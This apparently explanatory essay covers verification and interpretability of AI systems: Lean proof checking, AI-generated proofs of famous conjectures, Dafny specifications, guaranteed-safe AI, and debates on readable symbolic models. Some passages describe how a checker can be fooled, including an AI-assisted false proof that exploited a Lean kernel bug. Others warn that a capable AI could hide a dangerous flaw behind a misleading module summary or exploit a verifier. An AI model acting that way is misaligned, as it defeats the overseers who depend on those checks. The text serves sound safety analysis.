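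Concept labels often reveal a reasoning shortcut, but they won't reveal this kind of leakage, because the predicted concept still matches its label. The 2023 driving experiment contains a possible sign of it. A network trained on concept labels alone scored 60.3 on concepts, and the answers that the rules then produced scored 64.8. Training on concepts and answers together raised the answer score to 68.2 but hardly changed the concept score, at 60.5. The experiment can't show whether the extra training improved the concepts that matter most for the answers or shifted the probabilities in ways that the concept score doesn't measure.

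Passing on only a yes or no for each concept closes most of this channel, because no decimals are left to encode extra information. But it also discards real uncertainty about the concepts and blocks the training signal, which relies on small changes in the probabilities. Fixed rules also help, because they can't learn to exploit a difference between 0.95 and 0.99.

Some designs let information bypass the concepts. The *semantic loss* method uses rules during training to penalise a network for inconsistent outputs, but after training the network produces its answers directly. On a restricted digit-addition task in the 2023 study, it scored 99.3 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits, so the digits it output would not have explained its sums.

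### Translating language into logic

In a related design, a language model translates a question into logic, and a separate program called a solver works out what follows. *A Survey of Neurosymbolic Answer Set Programming* (Rader and Russo, 2025) mentions a system of this kind applied to documents about the downing of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. Language models extracted the structure of the arguments, and a solver used that structure to try to prove a claim.

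The solver's deductions are exact, but it can only work from the translation. Consider a museum's rule for visitors:

```
sentence:            Visitors may enter only if they have a ticket.
correct translation: may_enter(x) implies has_ticket(x)
wrong translation:   has_ticket(x) implies may_enter(x)
```

If Ana has a ticket, the wrong version lets the solver prove that she may enter. The original sentence doesn't imply this, since the museum might be closed or full. The proof is valid, so checking its steps would not reveal the problem.

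A translation can also go wrong by leaving out something that every reader knows. Suppose every dog in a shelter is vaccinated, and Rex is a dachshund in that shelter. Unless the translation adds that dachshunds are dogs, the solver can't prove that Rex is vaccinated. Ordinary logic then leaves it undecided whether he is. Answer set programming, the kind of logic that Rader and Russo survey, can treat missing facts as false, as Cyc's rule about groups of animals does, so a system using it could conclude that Rex is not vaccinated.

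A solver rejects a formula that breaks its grammar, and some systems send the error message back to the language model for another try. This doesn't help with the museum rule, because both versions are grammatical. Translating the sentence a second time might expose the mistake if the results differ, but the same model may make the same error twice. People who don't read logic can check a translation by judging concrete cases, such as whether anyone has broken the rule if a guard turns Ana away because the museum is full. The original sentence allows this, but the wrong formula doesn't.

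Mistranslations are in one respect easier to find than reasoning shortcuts, because someone who knows logic can compare the formula with the sentence, whereas reading the XOR rule would not reveal that a network had swapped 0 and 1. But the 2025 overview cites work by Stein and colleagues in which language models wrote both the concepts and the program for a task. The models produced badly grounded symbols and still achieved high accuracy, so here too, good answers are weak evidence that the symbols are well grounded.

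### What an audit of the rules can establish

Suppose an engineer reads the driving rules and finds them correct. If the system applies them to every input, the car is guaranteed to stop whenever the network reports a pedestrian. This guarantee doesn't hold for a system that uses the rules only during training, so an audit has to establish when the system applies the rules as well as what they contain.

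The engineer can't conclude that the car will stop whenever there *is* a pedestrian. A formal proof has the same limit. The earlier proof showed that a robot stays safe whatever its network outputs, but it relies on the safety check getting its information from another source, such as a sensor that reliably measures distance. If the car has only the network to detect pedestrians, no such proof is possible, because it would have to cover the case where the network outputs "no pedestrian" when there is one.

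Some verification tools use a trained network to define terms in the property they check. For example, an engineer might ask such a tool to prove that a car always stops for pedestrians, using a second network to define what counts as a pedestrian. If that network misclassifies pedestrians, the tool may prove a different property from the one the engineer intended.

Auditing the rules is much more useful when the concepts are also tested. If the rules are correct and the system settles on a definite value for each concept before applying them, every wrong answer involves at least one wrong concept. So if the network gets all the concepts right in 99% of images, at least 99% of the answers are right. To measure that accuracy, people have to label the concepts in a sample of images, and the result applies only to similar conditions. On real driving scenes, even the networks trained with concept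 labels were far from 99%.

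## Proofs and formal verification

Mathematical proofs don't depend on perception, and every term in them has an exact definition, so a computer can check the whole argument. In a *formal proof*, software checks every step against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, as the mathematician Thomas Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Mathematicians use several programs for this, and Lean is the most popular. In autumn 2026, AI systems produced Lean-checked proofs of several famous conjectures. Almost nobody understood some of these proofs at first, although Lean had already verified them.

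### Checking a proof without trusting its author

Here are two short theorems in Lean:

```
theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl
theorem twice (n : Nat) : n + n = 2 * n := by omega
```

Each theorem's statement comes just before `:=`, and its proof comes after. The first theorem is the opening example in LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems*. Its proof, `rfl`, stands for "reflexivity" and means that both sides compute to the same value. Lean's *kernel*, the small program that checks proofs, confirms this by doing the computation.

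The second theorem covers every natural number, so testing examples could never prove it. The word `omega` calls a search procedure for arithmetic, which constructs a much more detailed proof than the one written. The kernel then checks that proof step by step. If `omega` has a bug and constructs a faulty proof, the kernel rejects it, so a reader who trusts the kernel doesn't need to know how `omega` works.

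The same is true if a language model wrote the proof. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare Lean proofs to certificates in cryptography, which anyone can check efficiently without trusting whoever produced them. When the kernel accepts a theorem about every n, it has checked a proof that covers all values. This is a much stronger check than AlphaEvolve's evaluators, some of which tested a condition only at selected points.

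### What still has to be trusted

The kernel could be wrong. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with help from AI, and Lean accepted it. (The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd.) Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel had skipped a check on an unusual kind of definition. Another researcher reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", from which any statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report.

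The disproof also passed nanoda, an independently written checker, because the version used was a week old and had a different bug that let it through. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI had seen a report of nanoda's bug. The generator's opacity is therefore irrelevant only if the kernel is sound. A careless author is unlikely to find a rare bug, but a system that searches for any file the kernel will accept might, much as evolved programs found flaws in their evaluators.

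Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura reports that Lean comes with four extra kernels, one of which has a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Anthropic's Claude wrote both that kernel and its proof under close human supervision. The official kernel checks the proof, which assumes that the underlying set theory is consistent. A compiler bug could still cause errors, so the developers also translated the new kernel into another programming language. A false proof that relies on a bug in one kernel would now have to pass the others too.

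A reader also has to trust the axioms, the statements a proof may assume. According to Lean's reference manual, a tick beside a theorem means it follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. Anyone can write `axiom oops : 1 = 2` at the top of a file and then prove anything. This is easy to catch because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. `sorry`, a placeholder for an unfinished proof, also shows up in that list.

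Finally, someone has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This version is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but the error is easy to miss. It does little harm here because nobody can prove the false version. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds even though the statement is wrong.

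Some statements also depend on many definitions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is one of the longest in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest ones carefully. In other cases, the Lean code proves less than the paper does. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't said that it did, but a reader could easily assume so from the words "checked in Lean".

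Even with the right statement, the proof that Lean checks may differ from the one in the paper. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written argument. The theorem can still be true, since a different proof establishes it equally well. But people learn from the written version, which the kernel hasn't checked.

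### Which AI proofs people have understood

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a Lean certificate, along with hundreds of other results. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, no fast algorithm can do even slightly better than a standard approximation method unless P = NP. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently almost none of the released proofs had yet been understood by any human.

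Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards proving the conjecture. She found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help. It cited earlier work without explaining why it could be used despite known impossibility results. The claims she needed were scattered throughout the paper, so she asked OpenAI's model Astra to assemble them. She could tell that the proof relied on a strange new recursive construction, but she suspected that a more natural proof might exist. Later that month, theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quoted a mathematician's report that even experts found most or all of the papers hard to read. The mathematician also said that someone had asked Claude for a better write-up of the Unique Games proof and got one.

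The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture went better. It implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with vastly fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof found with an internal Claude model. Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that the proof had a Lean certificate and that human experts had read and understood it. Four computer scientists had already written an exposition. Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis in 2009, didn't yet understand the proof himself, but trusted it because of the certificate and the other experts.

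VP ≠ VNP is in between. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two similar-looking formulas for a square grid of numbers. Computing the determinant takes a manageable number of additions and multiplications, and the conjecture was that computing the permanent does not. Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs with Lean certificates on 23 November. A day later, Aaronson wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that, from what little he understood, both proofs compress the calculation in some highly nontrivial way and then apply diagonalisation, a century-old technique. His description outlines the strategy but does not explain why it works.

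These reports show that a certificate can be available long before an explanation. They don't establish that one proof is inherently clearer than another, because experts had more time to study the Aaronson–Ambainis proof. Aaronson had known about it for several weeks before the announcement, whereas he described the Unique Games proof a day after its release.

The gap may become much larger. Anthropic's models proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in November with 17.4 million lines of Lean. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 24 years of full-time work to read the code once. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson expects that mathematicians will probably need years to distil the ideas. He is confident in the result anyway. When he wrote, mathematicians had retracted several AI results that lacked Lean certificates, but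 none that had them. He also warns that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's remaining flaws to prove something false, though he sees no sign that this is happening.

In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results Lean has verified, but regards this belief as basically an appeal to authority until he has studied the argument. Understanding also has practical value. Researchers noticed a symmetry in FunSearch's program and used it to find much larger sets, which they couldn't have done with a certificate alone.

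### Making a proof easier to read

In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Stan Letovsky (2026) suggests judging a proof's comprehensibility partly by its length when it can use a shared library of known definitions and theorems. An AI may make a proof harder to follow by repeating a pattern many times without naming it. This measure is close to how DreamCoder builds its library, and unfamiliar definitions would limit it in the same way.

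If an AI shortens or reorganises a proof, Lean's kernel can confirm that the new version still proves the same statement, so a mathematician can safely ask for ten versions and read the clearest. Hales describes an AI-written proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions that went from about 500,000 lines to 200,000 after pruning. Nobody tested whether the shorter version was easier to understand, and pruning can remove explanations as well as repetition.

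People can also check AI-generated proofs. Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues published a faster algorithm for connecting the points of a network at the lowest total cost, and said that AI had generated the main ideas entirely. They checked the argument carefully, then simplified it.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now asks for evidence that authors have done something like this. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them, so a speaker might be unable to answer basic questions. Each submission to the 2027 conference therefore needs a video in which an author explains the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes and cover the main ideas, the difficulties and how the authors overcame them. Reviewers could not learn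 any of this, or whether an author understands the work, from a Lean certificate. Authors may use AI to prepare their slides, but one of them has to give the talk, and reviewers can reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Formal verification of software works in a similar way. *AlgoVeri (2026)*, a collection of test problems, divides a verified program into an implementation, a specification and a proof that the first satisfies the second. In Dafny, a language designed for verification, programmers write the specification next to the code, and an SMT solver tries to complete the proof. Here is a program that is supposed to sort a list of whole numbers:

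```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The line that starts with `ensures` is a *postcondition*, which has to be true of every output. It requires that no number in the output `b` is larger than a later one. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list, but Dafny verifies it because an empty list contains no numbers that could be out of order.

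Requiring the output to be as long as the input doesn't solve the problem, because a program could return [0, 0, 0] for [3, 1, 2]. Requiring it to contain the same values isn't enough either, since [1, 1, 2] has the same values as [2, 1, 2] but not the same number of each. The usual repair is to add a second postcondition:

```
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

A multiset records how many times each value occurs but ignores the order. Together, the two lines require the output to be the input rearranged in ascending order, so Dafny now rejects the program that returns an empty list. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze, 2025) specifies sorting in the same way.

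The repaired specification still leaves out speed. A program that tries every possible ordering until it finds a sorted one would satisfy it, even though a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10^18 orderings. Verification lets the reader check two lines instead of a whole program, but those lines have to include everything the reader cares about.

Specification errors also occur outside textbooks. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an existing system in which a language model writes Dafny code that is then converted to Python. On 164 short programming problems, with ten attempts at each, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved only basic facts about them, such as that they always finish. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately written specification.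 Vempaty and colleagues criticize the use of the acceptance rate as a measure of success rather than the original system, which was designed to check its answers by running tests.

They also built VCG, a system that rejects any component whose postconditions don't refer to the specification. Even then, 11.5% of the verified programs on one set of problems and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. The most likely reason is that the programs' specifications missed part of the task, although faulty tests or errors in converting the programs from Dafny could also explain some failures.

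One remedy is to test the specification on examples. For the input [3, 1, 2], a correct sorting specification should accept [1, 2, 3] and reject both the empty list and [0, 0, 0]. The first version of the postcondition accepts all three, so the test reveals the mistake without anyone reading the logic. Testing can't reveal a missing requirement that none of the examples cover.

### How often AI writes verified code

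The success rate depends heavily on how much of the job the AI has to do:

| Test | What the AI has to write | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, at release | Hints for the proof | 68% |
| DafnyBench, 2026 | Hints for the proof | 92.7% |
| Vericoding benchmark in Dafny, 2025 | Program and proof | 82.2% |
| The same in Verus, 2025 | Program and proof | 44.3% |
| The same in Lean, 2025 | Program and proof | 26.8% |
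| VeriContest competition problems, 2026 | Specification, program and proof | 5.5% (GPT-5.5), 7.8% (VCG) |

In DafnyBench, people have already written the program and the specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports the original score, by Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The later score is from *AxDafny* (2026), which used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and verified 725 of 782 programs. The vericoding benchmark has over 12,000 problems and supplies only the specification. Its figures, from *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), count a problem as solved if any of the models tested solved it. The best single model, GPT-5, solved 30.9% of the problems in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, and 17.9% in Lean. The two VeriContest results come from different procedures, so they don't show that VCG is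 better than GPT-5.5.

A shortage of examples is one reason for the low scores. The largest earlier public collection of Dafny programs had fewer than 800 files. Poesia, Henniger and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Disco*, used language models to produce over 100,000 verified programs in Dafny, Verus and Frama-C, a tool for programs in C. Because the models' own ideas soon became repetitive, one group of models reads the introductory file of a randomly chosen software project and drafts a small program to be verified on a related theme. A second group repairs programs that fail, using the verifier's error messages, and a third extends the ones that work. After training on this data, a fairly small open model, Qwen 2.5-Coder 32B, performed about as well as Claude 4.5 Opus on some verification tasks. The generated specifications don't have to meet any user's needs, so these programs don't show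 that AI can specify what people want.

Proofs are probably becoming easier to write, which makes the specification a larger share of what people still have to get right. Hales notes that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 years of work and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which its AI had written 13 million lines in 11 days. Software companies already use automated provers on a large scale. Clark Barrett, who co-created the SMT solver cvc5 and co-founded a verification company, says in Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* that Amazon's systems call cvc5 billions of times a day.

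### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a general limit on checking programs. For any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can correctly tell, for every program, whether the program has it.

No checker can always determine whether a program will ever print LAUNCH. Suppose one could. Take any program P and write a new one that runs P, discards whatever P prints, and then prints LAUNCH. The new program prints LAUNCH exactly when P finishes, so the checker could determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

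The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a *particular* program never prints LAUNCH. It also allows a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", as Dafny in effect does when it fails to complete a proof. A company could require every program to come with a proof of safety and refuse to run the rest. It would reject some safe programs that nobody could prove safe, but it would never have to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe.

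Another option is to use a restricted language. If a DSL has no loops and its inputs have a fixed size, a checker could in principle try every input. The same is true of a single pass through an ordinary neural network, which always finishes after a fixed number of steps. Rice's theorem therefore gives programs no advantage over networks. The main obstacles to verifying networks are their size and their lack of separable parts, both of which Chaudhuri named.

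### Guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers want similar guarantees for AI systems that act in the physical world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose combining a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, with a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a proof that the AI meets the specification, provided the world model is right.

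Suppose an AI controls the inlet valve of a 100-litre water tank. The world model says that at most 8 litres flow in per minute when the valve is open, and none when it is shut. The specification says that the tank must never overflow. Once a minute, a short program checks the level and lets the AI keep the valve open only if the tank holds less than 90 litres. The level then stays below 90 + 8 = 98 litres, whatever the AI does. (Like the first sorting specification, this one is incomplete. An AI that never lets in any water satisfies it.)

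*Provably Safe Systems* (Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, 2023) argues that proof is the only path to controlling AI much more intelligent than people. Such an AI might outwit human overseers or find gaps in any set of tests, but it can't produce a valid proof of a false statement. People don't need to find the proofs themselves, because AI can find them and a small checker can confirm them. The proofs of autumn 2026 make this division of labour much more plausible than it was in 2023. The false disproof of Collatz is a warning that the checker has to be extremely reliable if a capable AI has a reason to attack it.

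Andrew Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof is about a model, not the world. In the tank example, the valve might stick. Dickson argues that the threats people worry about most, such as engineered diseases, involve systems far too complicated to model well enough for a strong guarantee, and that the necessary measurements often don't exist. Anyone can copy a verified program exactly, but a proof about a physical device holds only while the device matches its description, so someone has to keep inspecting it. Finding proofs faster doesn't help much with these problems.

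Engineers can partly answer the objection by making the world model more pessimistic. If the valve may take an extra minute to close, the level could reach almost 90 + 8 + 8 = 106 litres, and the proof fails. Lowering the limit from 90 litres to 80 keeps the level below 96 and restores the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow probabilistic guarantees and world models that represent uncertainty. But someone still has to think of the slow valve, or measure how often valves fail. The safety check also needs a reliable reading of the water level, just as the driving rules needed correct concepts.

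The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop this approach, with Dalrymple as its first director. It focused on bounded engineering problems, such as balancing an electricity grid, where good mathematical models already exist. Dickson's objection is weaker for these problems than for a general-purpose AI that can talk to people and buy things.

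For some of the more complicated threats, it may be possible to prove a narrower property. Nobody can currently prove that an arbitrary DNA sequence is harmless, because that would require an adequate model of the human body. It is much more realistic to prove that the software of a DNA-synthesis machine rejects every order without a valid authorisation code. That proof would rely on the hardware working as described and on nobody tampering with it, and it would not protect against an authorised person ordering something dangerous.

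## Whether names and structure keep a large symbolic model readable

A proof covers only the properties that someone has written down. To notice anything else about a program, someone has to read it, and readers depend heavily on names such as `Sort` or "distance". In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that such names make symbolic models look much easier to understand than they are.

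### The sprinkler network

Wentworth's example is a *causal network*, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The season affects whether it rains and whether a garden sprinkler runs. Rain and the sprinkler can each make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. Here is the network without labels, beside two ways of labelling it:

| Without labels | As a model of a pavement | As a model of sleep |
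|---|---|---|
| V1 → V2 | season → sprinkler | season → room temperature |
| V1 → V3 | season → rain | season → exercise |
| V2 → V4 | sprinkler → wet pavement | room temperature → sleep quality |
| V3 → V4 | rain → wet pavement | exercise → sleep quality |
| V4 → V5 | wet pavement → slippery pavement | sleep quality → next day's productivity |

A full model also needs numbers, such as a 70% chance that V5 is true when V4 is. A program that reasons with the network uses only the arrows and the numbers, so its output is the same whether V5 is labelled "slippery pavement" or "productive day".

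For Wentworth, interpreting a model means finding out what its internal variables correspond to in the world. A fair test would be to delete the labels and try to recover the variables' meanings. Neural network researchers already face this problem when they look for a neuron that responds reliably to trees. Wentworth sees no reason it should be easier for the unlabelled causal network. He suggests we may be lucky that deep learning is ahead, since nobody assumes they know what an unlabelled neuron means.

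Wentworth is right that a label doesn't prove what a variable represents. The driving network that reported pedestrians as red lights had clear labels. In the discussion under the post, he extended the argument to ordinary software, where a variable can come to mean something other than what its name suggests, as "significance" did in MYCIN. He added that, for systems of the same size, the problem is much worse when a machine generates them.

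A reader can still learn something from the unlabelled network. The only arrow into V5 comes from V4, so anyone who knows V4 can ignore V1, V2 and V3 when predicting V5. Ash Gray, another participant in the discussion, noted that "interpretability" can refer to how a model's parts combine to produce its output or to what the parts stand for. Wentworth's argument concerns only the second. An unlabelled decision tree would still be easier to follow from input to output than an unlabelled neural network.

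Many labels are also trustworthy because of where they came from. Alex Khripin pointed out that "season" can come from a calendar and "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve. The argument against trusting labels is much stronger for variables that a system invents while learning, because nobody measured them or wrote down what they mean.

Khripin also gave the example of a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels. By Wentworth's definition, the detector isn't interpretable as a tree detector, because "tree" is the wrong name for what it detects. But anyone who ignores the label and reads the code can predict that the detector will fail in autumn, which is what they need to know before using it.

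### What a restricted language adds

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes agreed with much of the post but thought its title was too strong, because a symbolic model may need far fewer parts than a neural network. If a probabilistic program solves a task with 5 unlabelled parameters and a neural network needs 5,000, the program is obviously easier to understand. If the program needs a trillion and the network a quadrillion, nobody can understand either one.

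The symbolic model probably won't always be much smaller. Another comment under Wentworth's post argued that a model can have few parameters if people already understand the process well enough to constrain it, as in a physics experiment, or if the data is so noisy that only a simple pattern can be recovered. Much of everyday life meets neither condition.

Another reply was that a program that reasons over a causal network only combines probabilities along the arrows, so it has less room for unexpected calculations than a neural network has. If researchers discovered that a neural network was doing this internally, they would count it as major progress, even if its causal network was too large to read. Anyone who builds a causal network knows this from the start. Wentworth partly accepted this point. But the advantage depends on using a restrictive language. A Python program can carry out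 any calculation, including running a neural network, so knowing that a system outputs a Python program rules out almost no calculations.

A participant who works on probabilistic programming added that designers usually build a language from units that mean something to people. For example, Feras Saad and colleagues built a system in 2019 that explains a series of measurements with formulas whose parts stand for patterns such as a linear trend, a repeating cycle or a sudden change. An analyst can tell from these formulas how likely the series is to have a cycle. The system can combine the parts in new ways as it searches for formulas, but each part keeps its meaning.

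Chess shows how well this can work. Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, describe a system that learns chess tactics as logical rules. In the rules' vocabulary, a fork (a move that attacks two pieces at once) looks roughly like this:

```
moving a piece from square A to square B is a fork if, after the move,
    the piece on B attacks something on square C
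    and the piece on B attacks something on square D
    and C and D are different squares
```

The rules of chess define "attacks" exactly, so a programmer can check that the code with that name matches the definition. "Pedestrian" has no exact definition that would allow the same check. Names are therefore reliable in a domain-specific language for chess or list processing, but much less reliable in a system that learns its own concepts from images.

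### What experiments on readers have found

Descriptive names help programmers understand code, but they don't seem to account for most of its readability. Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt (2017), in *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, asked 72 professional developers to find defects in short pieces of code. The developers worked about 19% faster when variable names were whole words than when they were single letters or abbreviations. That gain is useful but far smaller than the difference in readability between a program and a table of weights. Evidently the developers could work out a lot from the structure of the code. The programming language's built-in words, which stayed the same, also gave them help that Wentworth's test would remove.

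Bad names can cancel the benefit. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension* (2017), Avidan and Feitelson gave nine professional developers six pieces of code from real software, with either the original variable names or single letters. For three of the six, the original names made no significant difference, which Avidan and Feitelson attributed to poor or even misleading names. Nine people is a very small sample, but the result fits Wentworth's warning and LILO's trouble with incorrect automatic descriptions.

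*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested simple models rather than code. People estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and only some people could see the formula. The models behaved identically. People who saw a formula with two facts were the best at predicting the model's output, so a small, visible model was more legible. But people who could see the formula were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

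This is a serious problem for the safety case for readable systems, which assumes that a person who can see how a system works will catch its errors. The participants weren't experts asked to audit the model, and a careful auditor would presumably do better. But Lipton's pneumonia example also depends on a doctor noticing the one wrong part of a plausible formula.

Hardly anyone has run such tests on learned programs. Krishnan and colleagues observe that researchers have focused on learning game strategies and paid much less attention to whether players can understand the results. They leave that test for future work and suggest substitutes in the meantime, such as a model's size and the number of separate ideas a reader must hold in mind, which earlier research had linked to interpretability. Their chess system imitated beginners better than random play did, but nobody yet knows whether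 its rules would teach a beginner anything.

### Reading ten million lines

These experiments used models and programs that fit on a page. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, the participant who works on probabilistic programming argued that much larger symbolic models can also be usable, citing the Unity game engine, Pixar's software for simulating light, and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics around the world. Each may be too complex for one person to understand fully, but people built them and can still correct and extend them.

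Byrnes replied that a comparison with neural networks misses his concern, which is that neither kind of system would be readable by the time it reached general intelligence. He accepted that a program that models handwriting can be both useful and readable, but one that also covers the colour of tyres, the etiquette of wearing white and the tricks mathematicians use might be a billion times more complicated. *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?* (Byrnes, 2025), a later post, considers what would happen if people wrote such facts directly into the source code. "Tyres are usually black" needs exceptions for other types of tyre and for tyres covered in mud, as does nearly every other such fact. He concluded that the code would become so long and complex as to be basically inscrutable. Cyc's designers went part of the way towards such a system, with 30 million assertions.

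Game engines are weaker evidence against this than they appear. A game engine contains general rules about how objects move and collide, while artists and designers supply the contents of each game in separate files. An epidemic simulator similarly applies a few rules about infection to large tables of population and travel data. The rules stay short because physics and epidemiology are unusually well understood. A general model of the world would need to include much that nobody has managed to express as short rules.

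Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, found that reviewers who read no more than 200 lines an hour caught over half of the defects in a program. At 200 lines an hour, ten million lines would take 50,000 hours to read, which is about 25 years of full-time work for one person or three months for a hundred people. A large company could afford this once for an important system, although the reviewers would still miss many defects. It couldn't repeat the review every week for a system that keeps rewriting itself. Some AI-written proofs are already longer than ten million lines.

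Splitting a program into modules reduces how much someone has to read to understand one part of it. Suppose the ten million lines form 1,000 modules of 10,000 lines, and each module begins with a 200-line description of what it does. To understand one module that uses five others, someone can read that module and the five descriptions, a total of 11,000 lines. At 200 lines an hour, that takes 55 hours. Reading all 1,000 descriptions takes 1,000 hours, or about six months for one person.

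This works only if the descriptions are accurate and the modules don't affect one another in other ways. XCON's rules failed the second condition because any rule could affect any other through the shared memory. Human engineers keep modules separate because they have to maintain the code later. A search procedure favors separate modules only if its score rewards separation. DreamCoder's score rewards reusable routines, but a person may not be able to understand a routine on its own even if many programs call it.

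Shane Legg proved in 2006 that a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to some level of complexity must be roughly that complex itself. A very capable predictor therefore can't be short, but the theorem doesn't require it to be disorganised. People can look up an article in an encyclopedia even though the whole is too long to remember. I know of no theorem that settles whether a learned program the size of an encyclopedia would be organised like one.

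### Handing the reading to AI

AI can read much faster than 200 lines an hour, and it can rename variables, summarise modules and answer questions about code. People can decide how far to trust the summaries by checking a random sample. Suppose an AI summarises all 1,000 modules, and people compare 60 of the summaries with the code, which takes 3,000 hours. If 5% of the summaries were wrong, the sample would have a more than 95% chance of including at least one of them. So people can establish that the summaries are mostly right in about 6% of the time it would take to read all the code.

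But if only one module is dangerous and its summary conceals this, a sample of 60 modules has a 6% chance of including it. Sampling works well for finding ordinary mistakes, which tend to occur throughout a program, but poorly for finding a deliberately hidden flaw. To find such a flaw, reviewers would need a mechanical check that covers every module, or several AI reviewers that are unlikely to miss the same flaws.

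People may also understand less when AI does more of the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software developers to complete tasks with a programming library they hadn't used before. In a quiz immediately afterwards, developers who had used an AI assistant averaged 50%, and those who had worked without one averaged 67%. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who only had it write the code. The study measured what people learned about the library, so it is only indirect evidence of how well they would review a large program.

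A program's legibility is of little use if nobody has a reason to read it. The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve are a more direct example, since they mostly judged its programs by their results instead of reading the code.

### The price of readability

Because long programs are hard to read, designers might try to make a system learn in a more readable form. The usual objection is that a small reward for simplicity leaves the system about as messy as before, while a large one removes the flexibility that made it capable. Deep learning works well partly because training can settle on whatever internal concepts fit the data best, whether or not people recognise them. The same dilemma arises in a search over programs, where designers decide how heavily to penalise length and whether a program may call neural networks.

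Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI measured this trade-off in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping it able to do the task, and counted the connections in the *circuit* that remained.

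Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks had nine connections. One neuron detected an opening quotation mark, another recorded which kind it was, and a later part of the network copied that information to the end of the text.

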